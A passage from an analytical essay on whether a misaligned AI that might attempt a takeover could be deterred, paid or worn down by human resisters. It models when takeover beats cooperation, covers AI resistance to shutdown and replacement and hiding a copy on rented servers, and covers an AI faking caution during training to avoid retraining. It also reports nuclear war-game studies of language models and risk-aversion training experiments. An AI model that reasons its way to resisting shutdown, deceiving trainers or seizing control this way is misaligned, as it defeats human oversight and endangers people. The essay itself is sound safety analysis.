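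| Discount factor (d) | Chance of shutdown per period (s) | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8r |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75r |
| 0.99 | 10% | 89.8r |
| 0.9 | 1% | None |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7r |

The table suggests two ways to deter a patient AI. If the chance of shutdown is 1%, people could threaten the AI with damage worth more than 48.75r, or they could convince it that the chance is only 0.1%, in which case a threat of just over 8r would be enough. But frightened people would probably become readier to shut the AI down, making the second approach harder. Saklakov notes that the AI could have more incentive to confront people if it expected an imminent attack.

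The formula can also describe an AI that is already fighting and could return to human control. C is then the cost of finishing the war, and s is the chance that the AI is shut down after giving up. An attack would probably make people much less willing to keep the AI running. If the chance of shutdown rose from 1% to 10%, a cost of 60r that would have deterred the AI from attacking would no longer be enough to make it give up.

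Saklakov's results depend on some strong assumptions, including that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, an AI with d = 0.99 and s = 0.01 would need about a 51% chance of success before an attempt was worth making, even if the attempt had no other downside.

The model also assumes that shutdown is worth nothing to the AI. If the system that replaced the AI would serve its goals half as well, the largest loss it would accept to fight falls from 48.75r to about 24r.

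The reassuring result for impatient AI systems is also fragile. At d = 0.9, confrontation fails to benefit the AI only because the AI loses a whole period's reward while it carries out the takeover. If it could earn its usual reward during that period, a takeover that was certain to succeed and involved no other losses would benefit any AI that valued the future at all.

### Delay against safety

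An AI could be much more patient than any in Saklakov's examples. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that, on his most conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling the rest of the universe loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if their resources are usable for a billion years, 1% of their total value is worth ten million years of use. Any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last for years or decades.

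Bostrom's argument is about human utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing. Extending it to an AI is an inference that holds only if the AI similarly adds up value across space and time, with little or no discounting of the future. By Bostrom's figures, such an AI should accept a thousand-year war if that raised its chance of lasting success by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Delay, the main harm guerrillas can inflict on a stronger enemy, would therefore be almost useless against this AI.

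The losses from forgone growth also look smaller over such a long period. A unit diverted today means 128 fewer units in seven years, but no economy can keep doubling forever. Once the AI has expanded into everything it can reach, its early losses will only have delayed it. If its output doubled every year, losing half of its machines would delay it by about a year, and losing 1% would delay it by about five days.

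Nobody knows whether an AI trained with current methods would care about the distant future. If it cared mainly about tasks that take a few weeks, a month's delay could matter a great deal to it.

### Rivals and replacement

Even a patient AI might be in a hurry if it had a rival. Suppose two AI systems each have 100 units of resources and double them every year. If the first loses half its resources in a war with people, it has 50 units against the rival's 100. Both keep doubling, so the first AI holds a third of the total instead of half and never catches up.

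In this situation, the opportunity cost of fighting people could be high enough that the AI would concede something. If it gave them 10 of its units to avoid the war, it would have about 47% of the two systems' combined resources instead of 33%. It would still have to trust people not to take the 10 units and then help the rival anyway.

Competition could also make the AI attack sooner. Saklakov suggests that if there were two misaligned AI systems, one might confront people first to gain an advantage over the other. An AI that had to win quickly would have less use for slow containment, and might choose a more violent method if it was faster.

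The prospect of replacement creates a different kind of time pressure. Developers regularly replace their models with newer ones, which might have different goals, so an AI that cares about the distant future may have little time to secure it. In Saklakov's model, replacement has the same effect as shutdown. With d = 0.99 and a 20% chance of replacement in each period, an AI can expect only about 4.8r from cooperating, so it would sacrifice up to about 94r to break free.

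An AI in this position might attack before it was ready, which would give people a better chance of defeating it. People could reduce the pressure to attack early by making a believable promise to preserve the AI's weights and run it again later. But that pressure lasts only while people can replace the AI, so once it had secured control, it could be patient again.

Bostrom described a similar problem for people who care only about those already alive. Everyone they care about would be dead after a delay of ten million years, so they have to trade some safety for speed. An AI that expected a successor with different goals would face much the same trade-off.

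### Would an AI bother people it didn't need?

A powerful AI might do better to pursue its other goals than to fight people. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion that followed it, Matthew Barnett (2024) argued that harming humans would become easier for AI systems as they took over the economy, but also less important. Similarly, few people today have a reason to act against hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone's plans. More people would have a reason if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments.

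Barnett recognised that people also kill wild animals they have nothing against, by clearing forests and building roads. He thought humans would fare better than animals because they can negotiate and make agreements. AI systems might also adopt rules that protect weaker agents, since more advanced systems could one day surpass them too. People might also enhance their own abilities enough to keep up.

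A few months earlier, Yudkowsky had argued against a similar claim some people had made, that superintelligent systems would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He pointed out that the Earth receives a little less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, and that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that much energy to keep the Earth lit. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of about $170 billion, for $77. Being able to afford it easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to hand it over.

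Giving up that sunlight would be a very small sacrifice for the AI, but killing everyone to avoid it might also take few resources. If the AI's output was no longer growing and it discounted the future by 1% a year, giving up the sunlight forever would be equivalent to losing about 1.4 seconds of its total output. The AI would gain by killing everyone if that used less. The Sun produces an immense amount of energy in 1.4 seconds, so the resources needed to kill people probably wouldn't deter the AI.

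Barnett and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. Barnett asked whether an AI would have a reason to attack people, while Yudkowsky asked whether it would have a reason to leave them what they need to live. Hunter-gatherers, for example, can lose their forest even if they threaten nobody. Mohseni accepts that people would be no worse off if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. But an AI with an insatiable goal would also want the land, energy and materials that people use.

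Yudkowsky's comparison doesn't rule out an AI that cares about people a little, and $77 is not much to pay for something you want even slightly. But caring a little doesn't guarantee people a small share of the resources, because the AI might prefer to use every unit of that share for something else.

Mohseni calculated how much an AI would have to care if it didn't need people and had all the bargaining power. Let κ be how much the AI's own goal gains from one more unit of resources. Let u be how much people gain from one more unit when they are exactly as well off as they were before AI. The AI leaves them better off than that only if the weight it puts on human welfare, between 0 and 1, is greater than

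κ/(κ + u).

The weight has to be more than one half if κ and u are equal, and more than 0.99 if κ is 99 times u. Growth lowers the required weight only if it increases what people can do with an extra unit faster than it increases what the AI can do with one.

Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett, doubted that bargaining would save people who had nothing left to offer. He argued that AI systems that didn't care about humans could agree among themselves to kill everyone and take their property. People might bargain for something better, but the terms would get worse as the AI systems stood to lose less from a war, until people were "allowed to die painlessly if they don't resist". Barnett answered that AI would probably create so much wealth that even extortion wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, though he acknowledged he hadn't fully defended this claim.

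Barnett's argument is also least reassuring for resisters, because it applies to people who stay out of the AI's way. Unlike hunter-gatherers, a group that keeps cutting power lines gives the AI a reason to act against it. Sabotage could still protect the group if the group could survive an attempt to remove it, and if the AI believed that leaving the group alone would end the attacks.

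## Whether an AI tires of a long conflict

An AI that only weighed expected gains and losses would stop fighting when it learned that its prospects had worsened. People also tire of wars for reasons that have little to do with forecasts, such as losing relatives, feeling ashamed of what their army is doing, or just wanting their old lives back. If an AI had anything similar, its readiness to fight might decline over time even when the war was going as well as it had expected.

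### Grief, fatigue and new leaders

Grief builds up over a war. A country can train a new soldier, but the dead soldier's family is still bereaved years later, so every year of fighting adds to the number of people with a reason to want the war to end. Grief can also prolong a war, if people feel that stopping would mean the dead had died for nothing. The nearest equivalent for an AI is losing machines and instances. A destroyed instance might have learned something useful that the AI hadn't saved, such as how to keep a particular chip factory running. But that is a loss of output, and once the AI has made up for it, nothing like bereavement remains.

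Soldiers get tired and lose morale, but a model's weights don't change while it runs unless someone trains it further. An instance started on the thousandth day of a war is therefore the same as one started on the first day, apart from any records the AI gives it to read.

A new leader can end a war without admitting a personal mistake, because someone else started it. The closest equivalent for an AI is retraining or replacement, which developers who still control the weights can do without wearing the AI down. After a takeover, only the AI could change its goals, and it would usually keep them for the same reason it would resist retraining. However, an AI might have no pride or career to protect, in which case it could abandon a failing war sooner than a president would, once its estimate of its chances changed.

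### Goals that drift

An AI's goals might change without anyone deciding to change them, through goal drift, a gradual shift in what an AI agent is trying to do over a long task. An agent works from a record of what it has read and done. As that record grows, the agent may start to continue the patterns in it and pay less attention to its original instructions.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in their starting instructions and then exposed them to pressures towards competing goals. Every model drifted to some extent. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens of text (roughly 75,000 words) in the hardest setting.

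That is very short compared with a war, and the models are now old. The experiment also tested goals given in instructions. A misaligned AI's goals would probably come from its training and be stored in its weights, so a long record couldn't displace them. Its instances could still lose track of their part in the plan.

Suppose each instance has a 1% chance per month of drifting away from the war aim. After a year, about 11% will have drifted. If the AI replaces every instance with a fresh copy each month, the share never rises much above 1%. An AI that knew about drift could therefore easily limit it.

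Drift in the AI's goals wouldn't reliably help resisters, even if the AI failed to control it. One instance might stop guarding a bridge, but another might keep guarding it after a ceasefire. Drift would also make it harder for resisters to trust the AI to keep its side of a settlement. It would help them most if they could steer it, for instance by filling whatever the instances read with arguments for stopping. Like dropping leaflets on conscripts, this would rely on persuasion rather than exhaustion, and it would work only if the messages got through.

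### Simulated nuclear crises

No experiment has put an AI through a long war of its own. The nearest evidence comes from war games in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the leaders of countries. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategy professor Kenneth Payne set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

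The two fictional countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended move, and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 options described in words. Each had a hidden score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for nuclear attacks on the enemy's capital and population. Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis scored 0, a limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, and a threat to destroy cities scored 850.

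| Model | Games in which it reached 450 | Games in which it reached 850 | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The win columns leave out the games that models played against themselves.

Payne reports that 95% of the games saw tactical nuclear use, which he defines as choosing an option with a value of 450 or more. That range includes two options that only threaten cities, so the definition could count a game in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) first gives the same percentage for nuclear threats, then quotes Payne giving it for tactical use.

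No model ever chose any of the eight options below zero, which ranged from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. This is the most important result for war-weariness. The lowest option any model chose was the return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne wrote in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his summary of the study, that the models would reduce the violence but never give ground.

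Losing didn't wear the models down either. In games without a deadline, when the models recognised that they were losing and escalated, Claude's and Gemini's choices averaged more than 410 on the scale, and GPT-5.2's averaged 318. When GPT-5.2 played itself, one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns until the game ended, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

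Threats did little to make opponents back down. Of the 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", 27% were followed by the other side lowering its level of escalation on the next turn. It's hard to say whether the threats caused even that many reductions without knowing how often opponents would have stepped down anyway.

### Why the models may never have conceded

The rules gave the models little reason to concede. The side that chose the higher option generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, so a model that conceded while its opponent attacked would lose more than if it had done nothing. A game ended when one side gained enough territory or surrendered, when both launched all-out nuclear attacks, or when time ran out.

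None of these endings was a negotiated peace that left both sides with something. In the stopping condition, S was close to zero, so even a model weary of the war had almost nothing to gain by stopping. Fighting wore down both armies, but civilian deaths didn't affect the score.

The prompts pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, four regional partners would defect if the leader appeared weak. In another, the country that controlled more territory after 15 turns would win all of a mineral concession. In a third, defeat would mean the end of the country's independence, and the prompt included the words "all options must be considered". The audiences in these scenarios punished leaders for backing down, whereas the publics in Mack's cases punished governments for carrying on.

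The games were also short. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or roughly 37,000 per game between the two players. Each model could see what its opponent had announced and done over the last five turns. Serious betrayals stayed visible for longer in a separate record, but there was no comparable record of deaths.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises another part of the design, the simulated accidents. When a model chose an option of 125 or higher, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more violent, and never with a milder one. These accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament, both by GPT-5.2, which had chosen 725 in one case and 950 in the other. The essay also points out that even the most aggressive model chose 450 or more in at most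 11% of its actions.

This criticism undermines the more dramatic headlines, but it doesn't explain the lack of concessions. Accidents could affect a model only after it had chosen a nuclear option, so they couldn't have turned a concession into an attack. They may have indirectly discouraged concessions, because no model told its opponent that an escalation was accidental, and opponents mistook accidents for deliberate aggression.

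### Other war games

Different rules can produce much calmer play. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and could make any move they could describe. They avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

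They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they don't claim to know what made the difference. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out. If having an objective does cause escalation, that's worrying, because a misaligned AI has an objective by definition. The peaceful versions would then be better evidence about an AI adviser with no objective of its own.

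RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, argues that Payne's abstract scenarios offer little insight into how real crises escalate. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of more concrete conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining after severe damage. This may be partly because his setup required the model to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. Still, the results suggest that language models can represent a war that stops short of victory when the setup allows for one.

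A model's training text may also affect whether it tires of a conflict. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame training text that contains much about coercion and deterrence and relatively little about de-escalation. League and Dawson saw an extreme case of a model repeating history in their Napoleonic war games, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. A model that copies history this way could also copy war-weariness. The same training text describes the wars in Vietnam and Algeria, so an AI might give up in a situation that closely resembled them, even if it felt nothing like exhaustion.

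Payne's tournament had no human players, but he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that found language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports on an earlier war game in which five models escalated in ways that were difficult to predict. Companies have since replaced the models in all of these studies, and newer ones may behave differently.

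### What a fictional leader can tell us

A model in one of these games is playing a character. Payne's prompts described one of the leaders as unpredictable, cunning and tolerant of risk, and Gemini's talk of using its unpredictability as a tool partly repeats that description. The models also faced no consequences for losing a game. In Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation*, the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. An AI fighting for its own goals would have something to lose, which could make it more careful or more determined.

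The games are therefore weak evidence about how such an AI would behave. They do count against the hopeful assumption that a model trained to be helpful and harmless will look for a way to back down when a conflict becomes terrible. They don't show whether an AI would reject a good settlement, because nobody offered one.

They also show how easily an opponent can misjudge an AI's will. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, which Claude took as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won the game. Resisters who saw an AI hold back could easily make the same mistake.

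### Scruples left over from training

GPT-5.2's behaviour was the closest to moral revulsion in these games. Without a deadline, it tried to avoid escalation even as it lost territory, and its median peak escalation level was only 175. It lost all four of those games against other models. With a deadline, the median rose to 900, but GPT-5.2 still never deliberately chose the all-out attack on cities. When it chose several nuclear strikes at once, it limited them to military targets and wrote that it was avoiding population centres.

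Payne suspects that this restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers people prefer. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. He thinks the training sets a high threshold for violence, but that enough pressure can overcome it.

The deadlines may not have been the only source of pressure, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, some of which threatened the country with destruction. The two effects are hard to separate, but either way, GPT-5.2's restraint weakened when it faced a defeat it couldn't reverse. Resisters could therefore rely less on the AI's scruples the closer they came to winning. Mack saw the same pattern in people fighting for survival.

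An AI's scruples may also rule out too little to protect the people resisting it. An AI that refused to bomb a city might still take over the power stations that the residents need to survive, if it didn't think of that as an attack.

### An AI that cares a little about people

Some misaligned AI systems might place a little value on people's welfare while wanting other things more. Let w be the weight that an AI gives to human suffering, and h the extra suffering it expects if it fights on instead of settling. It then fights on while

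pV − c − wh > qS.

With the starting values from earlier, fighting on was worth 70 and settling 30. If h is 1,000, the AI stops once w exceeds 0.04. If V and S are ten times larger, fighting on is worth 880 before counting the suffering and settling is worth 300, so w has to exceed 0.58. As the stakes rise, both care and material losses have less influence on the AI's decision.

Care might also lead the AI to fight more gently. Suppose w is 0.05, and the AI can capture resisters instead of killing them. Capturing them raises its remaining cost from 20 to 50 but cuts the suffering from 1,000 to 100.

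| Choice | Calculation | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fight brutally | 90 − 20 − 50 | 20 |
| Settle | 0.5 × 60 | 30 |
| Fight gently | 90 − 50 − 5 | 35 |

The AI fights gently. Its care has saved lives, but the resisters have won no concession.

Although resisters can't make an AI care by destroying data centres, any care it already has can make their efforts more effective. In this example, they need to add just over 5 to the cost of the gentle war before the AI prefers to settle. If the AI had no care at all, they would have to add more than 40 to the cost of the brutal war.

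They could also try to appeal directly to the AI's care. Peaceful resistance, such as mass strikes or crowds standing in front of machines, might leave the AI unable to get its way without hurting people who posed no threat. This would not stop an AI with w equal to zero, unless the AI needed the strikers' labor. Even a caring AI might clear the crowd if it could do so harmlessly.

Care can also make an AI more determined. If it believed that people would be worse off governing themselves, for example because they might build a more dangerous AI, it would expect a settlement to cause more suffering than its own victory would. In the formula, h would be negative, and the more the AI cared, the longer it would fight.

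## Risk aversion over uncertain outcomes

An AI that never tired and cared nothing for people might still dislike taking chances. A takeover attempt can fail, so a risk-averse AI might instead accept a small payment that it was likely to receive.

### When extra resources matter less

Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 50% chance of $2.5 million, although the gamble is worth more on average. The first million would change their lives, and the next $1.5 million would change them less. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, where utility is a number that represents how an agent ranks its options.

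An AI could be risk-averse whatever its goal. If it wanted paperclips, for example, it might care a great deal about getting the first thousand and very little about getting the next billion.

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers train such preferences into AI systems on purpose, as a fallback in case the systems turn out misaligned. They recommend aiming for the utility function

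u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because an AI with this function makes the same choice about a given gamble whether it already has $1 or $1 million.

The utility function starts at 0 and climbs towards 1 without ever passing it, so even the entire universe can't be worth more than 1. With α = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $394 has a utility of 0.98. This AI would take $40 for certain (utility 0.33) over an even chance of $100 or nothing (expected utility 0.32), but it would gamble if the certain amount were $5.

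### The price of cooperation

Suppose this AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. Success has a utility of almost exactly 1, so rebelling is worth 0.5. The AI prefers to cooperate when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This holds when e^(−0.01x) is below 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. An offer of $394 would stop this AI from trying to take over the universe.

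A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of winning would want more than half the universe, even if it were certain that people would hand over that share. If it thought there was only a 51% chance that they would, it would want 98%.

The $394 is the present value of all the payments the AI expects to receive. Forethought calculates that if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day would be enough. That is roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charge for the same amount of output from their best models. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more, in case developers have misjudged how risk-averse the AI is or how much it trusts them.

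Paying the AI not to rebel would still be affordable if it were far less cautious than this. With α = 0.000001, it is close to risk-neutral about small sums and would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. The payment needed to prevent a rebellion rises 10,000-fold, to about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day.

Paying many instances could be expensive. If each instance cared only about its own pay, a million of them would cost $100,000 a day at the lower wage and $1 billion a day at the higher one. If they cared equally about each other's pay, a single wage would be enough for all of them. Forethought suggests that developers could defer much of the pay until they were richer, or run fewer copies once they knew a model was misaligned.

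Making the AI more risk-averse, by raising α, isn't always safer. Suppose it can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates when α = 0.01 but steals when α = 0.1, because $10 then gives it most of the utility it could ever have.

### Why doubt matters more than damage

The same calculation works for any chance of winning, p, and any chance that people pay, q. The AI cooperates when q(1 − e^(−αx)) is greater than p, so the payment has to satisfy

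x > (1/α) × ln(q/(q − p)).

This has a solution only if q is greater than p, meaning the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. Even an infinite payment has a utility of at most 1, so cooperating can never be worth more than q, while rebelling is worth p.

The limit also applies to a risk-neutral AI, and to any other AI that wouldn't value a payment more than victory. When q exceeds p, risk aversion means a small payment can secure a deal, but it can't make a deal possible when q is equal to or less than p.

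The table gives the smallest payment that works when α = 0.01, rounded up to the next dollar.

| AI's chance of winning | Chance that people pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 30% | 51% | $89 |
| 10% | 51% | $22 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 90% | 95% | $295 |
| 90% | 51% | No payment works |

If resisters cut the AI's chance of winning from 50% to 30%, the price of peace falls from $394 to $89. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning and only 51% trust in people, resisters first have to lower its chance of winning below 51% or raise its trust above 90%.

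Wearing the AI down achieves much less. Suppose victory would bring it $1 trillion, and resisters make the war so destructive that only $10 billion is left. With α = 0.01, $10 billion still has a utility of almost exactly 1, so the AI wants to win as much as before and the price of peace stays at $394. A risk-neutral AI would reduce its demand by 99%. The usual guerrilla method of reducing what the enemy gains from victory is therefore less effective against this kind of risk-averse AI than against a risk-neutral one.

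Resisters also have to lower the AI's estimate of its chances of winning, because making it less sure of that estimate isn't enough. If it thinks its chance is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, it treats the war as a 50% gamble, just as it would if it were sure the chance was 50%.

### Once the fighting has started

These calculations mostly concern an AI that hasn't yet rebelled. After an attack, the AI may face the exit problem again, expecting people to shut it down whatever they promise.

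Suppose the war has gone badly and the AI's chance of winning has dropped to 30%. Before the attack, it thought there was a 51% chance that people would pay, and an offer of $89 would have been enough to deter it. Now it thinks there is a 20% chance that they would pay. Fighting on is worth 0.3 and surrendering is worth at most 0.2, so no offer can stop the AI, which expects to lose but now finds surrender riskier than fighting.

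It might also look for a safer option than either. Since $400 is nearly as good as the universe to this AI, it could abandon the war and hide a single copy on some rented servers. If this gave it an 80% chance of keeping $400 worth of computing, hiding would be worth about 0.79. The fighting would end, but resisters couldn't be sure that the AI had given up, and it would have conceded nothing to them.

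If the AI wins, its caution becomes more dangerous. Suppose it controls $1 trillion in resources and the surviving humans have a 1% chance of eventually overthrowing it. A risk-neutral AI would spend up to about $5 billion to halve that risk. The risk-averse AI would spend $990 billion to do the same, since the remaining $10 billion is worth almost as much to it as the full trillion.

In principle, the AI could spend the $990 billion on buying people off. Giving away most of what it owns would hardly reduce its utility, so it would choose whichever option it thought was safest. But people who received that much money would usually become more dangerous to it. Killing or disarming them would probably look safer, unless the attempt might fail.

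Forethought considers a related worry, that a risk-averse AI might seize control to prevent a catastrophe. The CARA utility function falls steeply for outcomes below zero. Suppose an AI values each blue paperclip at a dollar and each red one at minus a dollar. With α = 0.01, a world with 2,000 red paperclips has a utility of about −485 million. The AI would give up a near-certain chance of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that world.

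Thornley and MacAskill reply that a payment can soften a catastrophe almost as effectively as a takeover can prevent one. They add a 20% chance of the red-paperclip catastrophe to the original case, in which rebellion has a 50% chance of success and people have a 51% chance of paying. A successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe, so rebelling would reduce its probability to 10%.

If the AI cooperates, the chance of catastrophe stays at 20%. But in slightly more than half of those cases, the AI will have used its payment to make 394 blue paperclips, which makes the catastrophe about 50 times less bad on its utility scale. That leaves a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe, which is just low enough for the AI to cooperate.

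This reply assumes that the AI could still receive and use its payment if the catastrophe happened, which is doubtful during a war. If the catastrophe it fears is that people will win and destroy everything it has made, they would probably take back its payment too.

The type of goal also matters. Forethought acknowledges that a risk-averse AI concerned only with human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out even worse futures. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies against combining this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation.

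A cautious AI might also want to take over because control would remove much of its uncertainty about the future. Even a small payment spent on paperclips could affect which people were born and what companies they founded, and so change the number of paperclips unpredictably.

Thornley and MacAskill calculate that the effect on the payment needed is tiny. If victory were worth only 1,000 paperclips, the payment would rise from 392.95 to 393.18 paperclips, however great the uncertainty. A failed rebellion would leave the AI exposed to the same uncertainty, so rebelling becomes less attractive too. The proof assumes that the AI still thinks payment is more likely than victory, and a war could easily change that.

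### Less warning of a takeover

Critics of the proposal object that risk-averse AI systems would give people no early warning. An AI with nothing to lose might attempt a takeover with a 1% chance of success. It would almost certainly fail, and people would learn of the danger while they could still respond. A well-paid risk-averse AI that was 95% sure of its wages would wait until its chance of success was close to 95%, so the first attempt anyone saw would probably succeed.

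However, failed attempts are a dangerous way to learn. If 50 AI systems each made an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one succeeded. The most convincing evidence would also come from attempts that got quite far, and those would probably have had more than a 1% chance of success.

Forethought hopes to get the evidence another way, by paying AI systems to reveal their misalignment. Developers could give an AI some money, let it choose how to spend it within safe limits, and see what it buys. But an AI that thought it was more likely to win than to be paid would have a reason to hide its goals.

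### Whether caution learned on small bets carries over

Developers have to train an AI on small gambles and hope that its caution extends to enormous ones, because they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world and then retrain it if it accepts.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested this mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained the model on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on hypothetical gambles with astronomically large prizes. Each test had a "cooperate" option with a higher chance of a modest gain and a "rebel" option with a lower chance of a vast one.

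They compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked answers that follow the CARA function with α = 0.01.
- Tie training does the same, but includes some questions where the best options are exactly equal in value.
- Direct preference optimisation shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the risk-averse one.
- Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs.

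| Method | Rate of choosing "cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 70% |
| Tie training | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

The effect held across a jump of up to 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in larger and smaller Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta. But even the best-trained versions of Qwen3-8B chose to rebel about a third of the time. If each choice were independent, a model that cooperated 70% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. The team concluded that the training isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

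Models recognised cautious reasoning more easily than they produced it. A reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them, rated risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons. The reward model could help developers train other models, but this result doesn't show that those models would act cautiously.

The training's success also depended heavily on the format of the questions. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley also worked on, kept the same kind of choice but changed the format, for example by replacing exact probabilities with words such as "likely" or by asking the model to divide a budget instead of picking from a menu. Two newer Qwen models trained with the first three of Zhang and colleagues' methods made the right choice only 46–57% of the time. When there was no menu, the models often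 put the whole budget into the gamble.

Dhoot and colleagues tried describing a cautious character instead. They wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", gave them to a copy of the model as instructions, and trained the original to answer as that copy would. The best versions of the two Qwen models then made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time in the new formats.

On Google's Gemma models, though, the older training methods did as well as this method or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

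As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. In Saklakov's model, impatience can make confrontation less attractive. But it would also mean that deferred payments, which some of the most useful deals rely on, have to be larger.

None of these experiments gave a model a real opportunity to rebel. An ambitious AI that understood its training could choose the cautious answers to avoid retraining, then behave differently later. Forethought hopes to prevent this by making the AI risk-averse before it has learned enough to deceive its trainers. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, learned to make risk-averse choices after training once on each of 32 examples.

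An AI might also decide on reflection that its caution made no sense, since it seems absurd to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill answer that CARA preferences are at least consistent. Some other risk-averse agents turn down a single gamble but accept a long series of such gambles, because the wins and losses should average out. A CARA agent that dislikes each of a set of independent gambles also dislikes the whole set, so expecting to face the choice many times gives it no reason to become bolder. This makes the preferences harder to argue against, but real AI systems would only approximate them.

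### How cautious current models are

Several leading models have become less risk-averse over time without special training. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or none. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.1 valued it at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, the closest to risk-neutral the test could measure.

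Newer models seem to apply a rule more often, and many just pick the option with the higher average payoff. Older models usually calculated the average correctly too, but the story around the gamble was more likely to change their choice.

An earlier study, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), examined 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2–8%. If both results are right, this effect hasn't been strong enough to stop several newer models from moving towards risk neutrality.

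Leading models become more cautious when more money is at stake. Mikaelson and colleagues tested gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million, each paying either half or one and a half times its average. The table shows how far below the average each model valued the gambles.

| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
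| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
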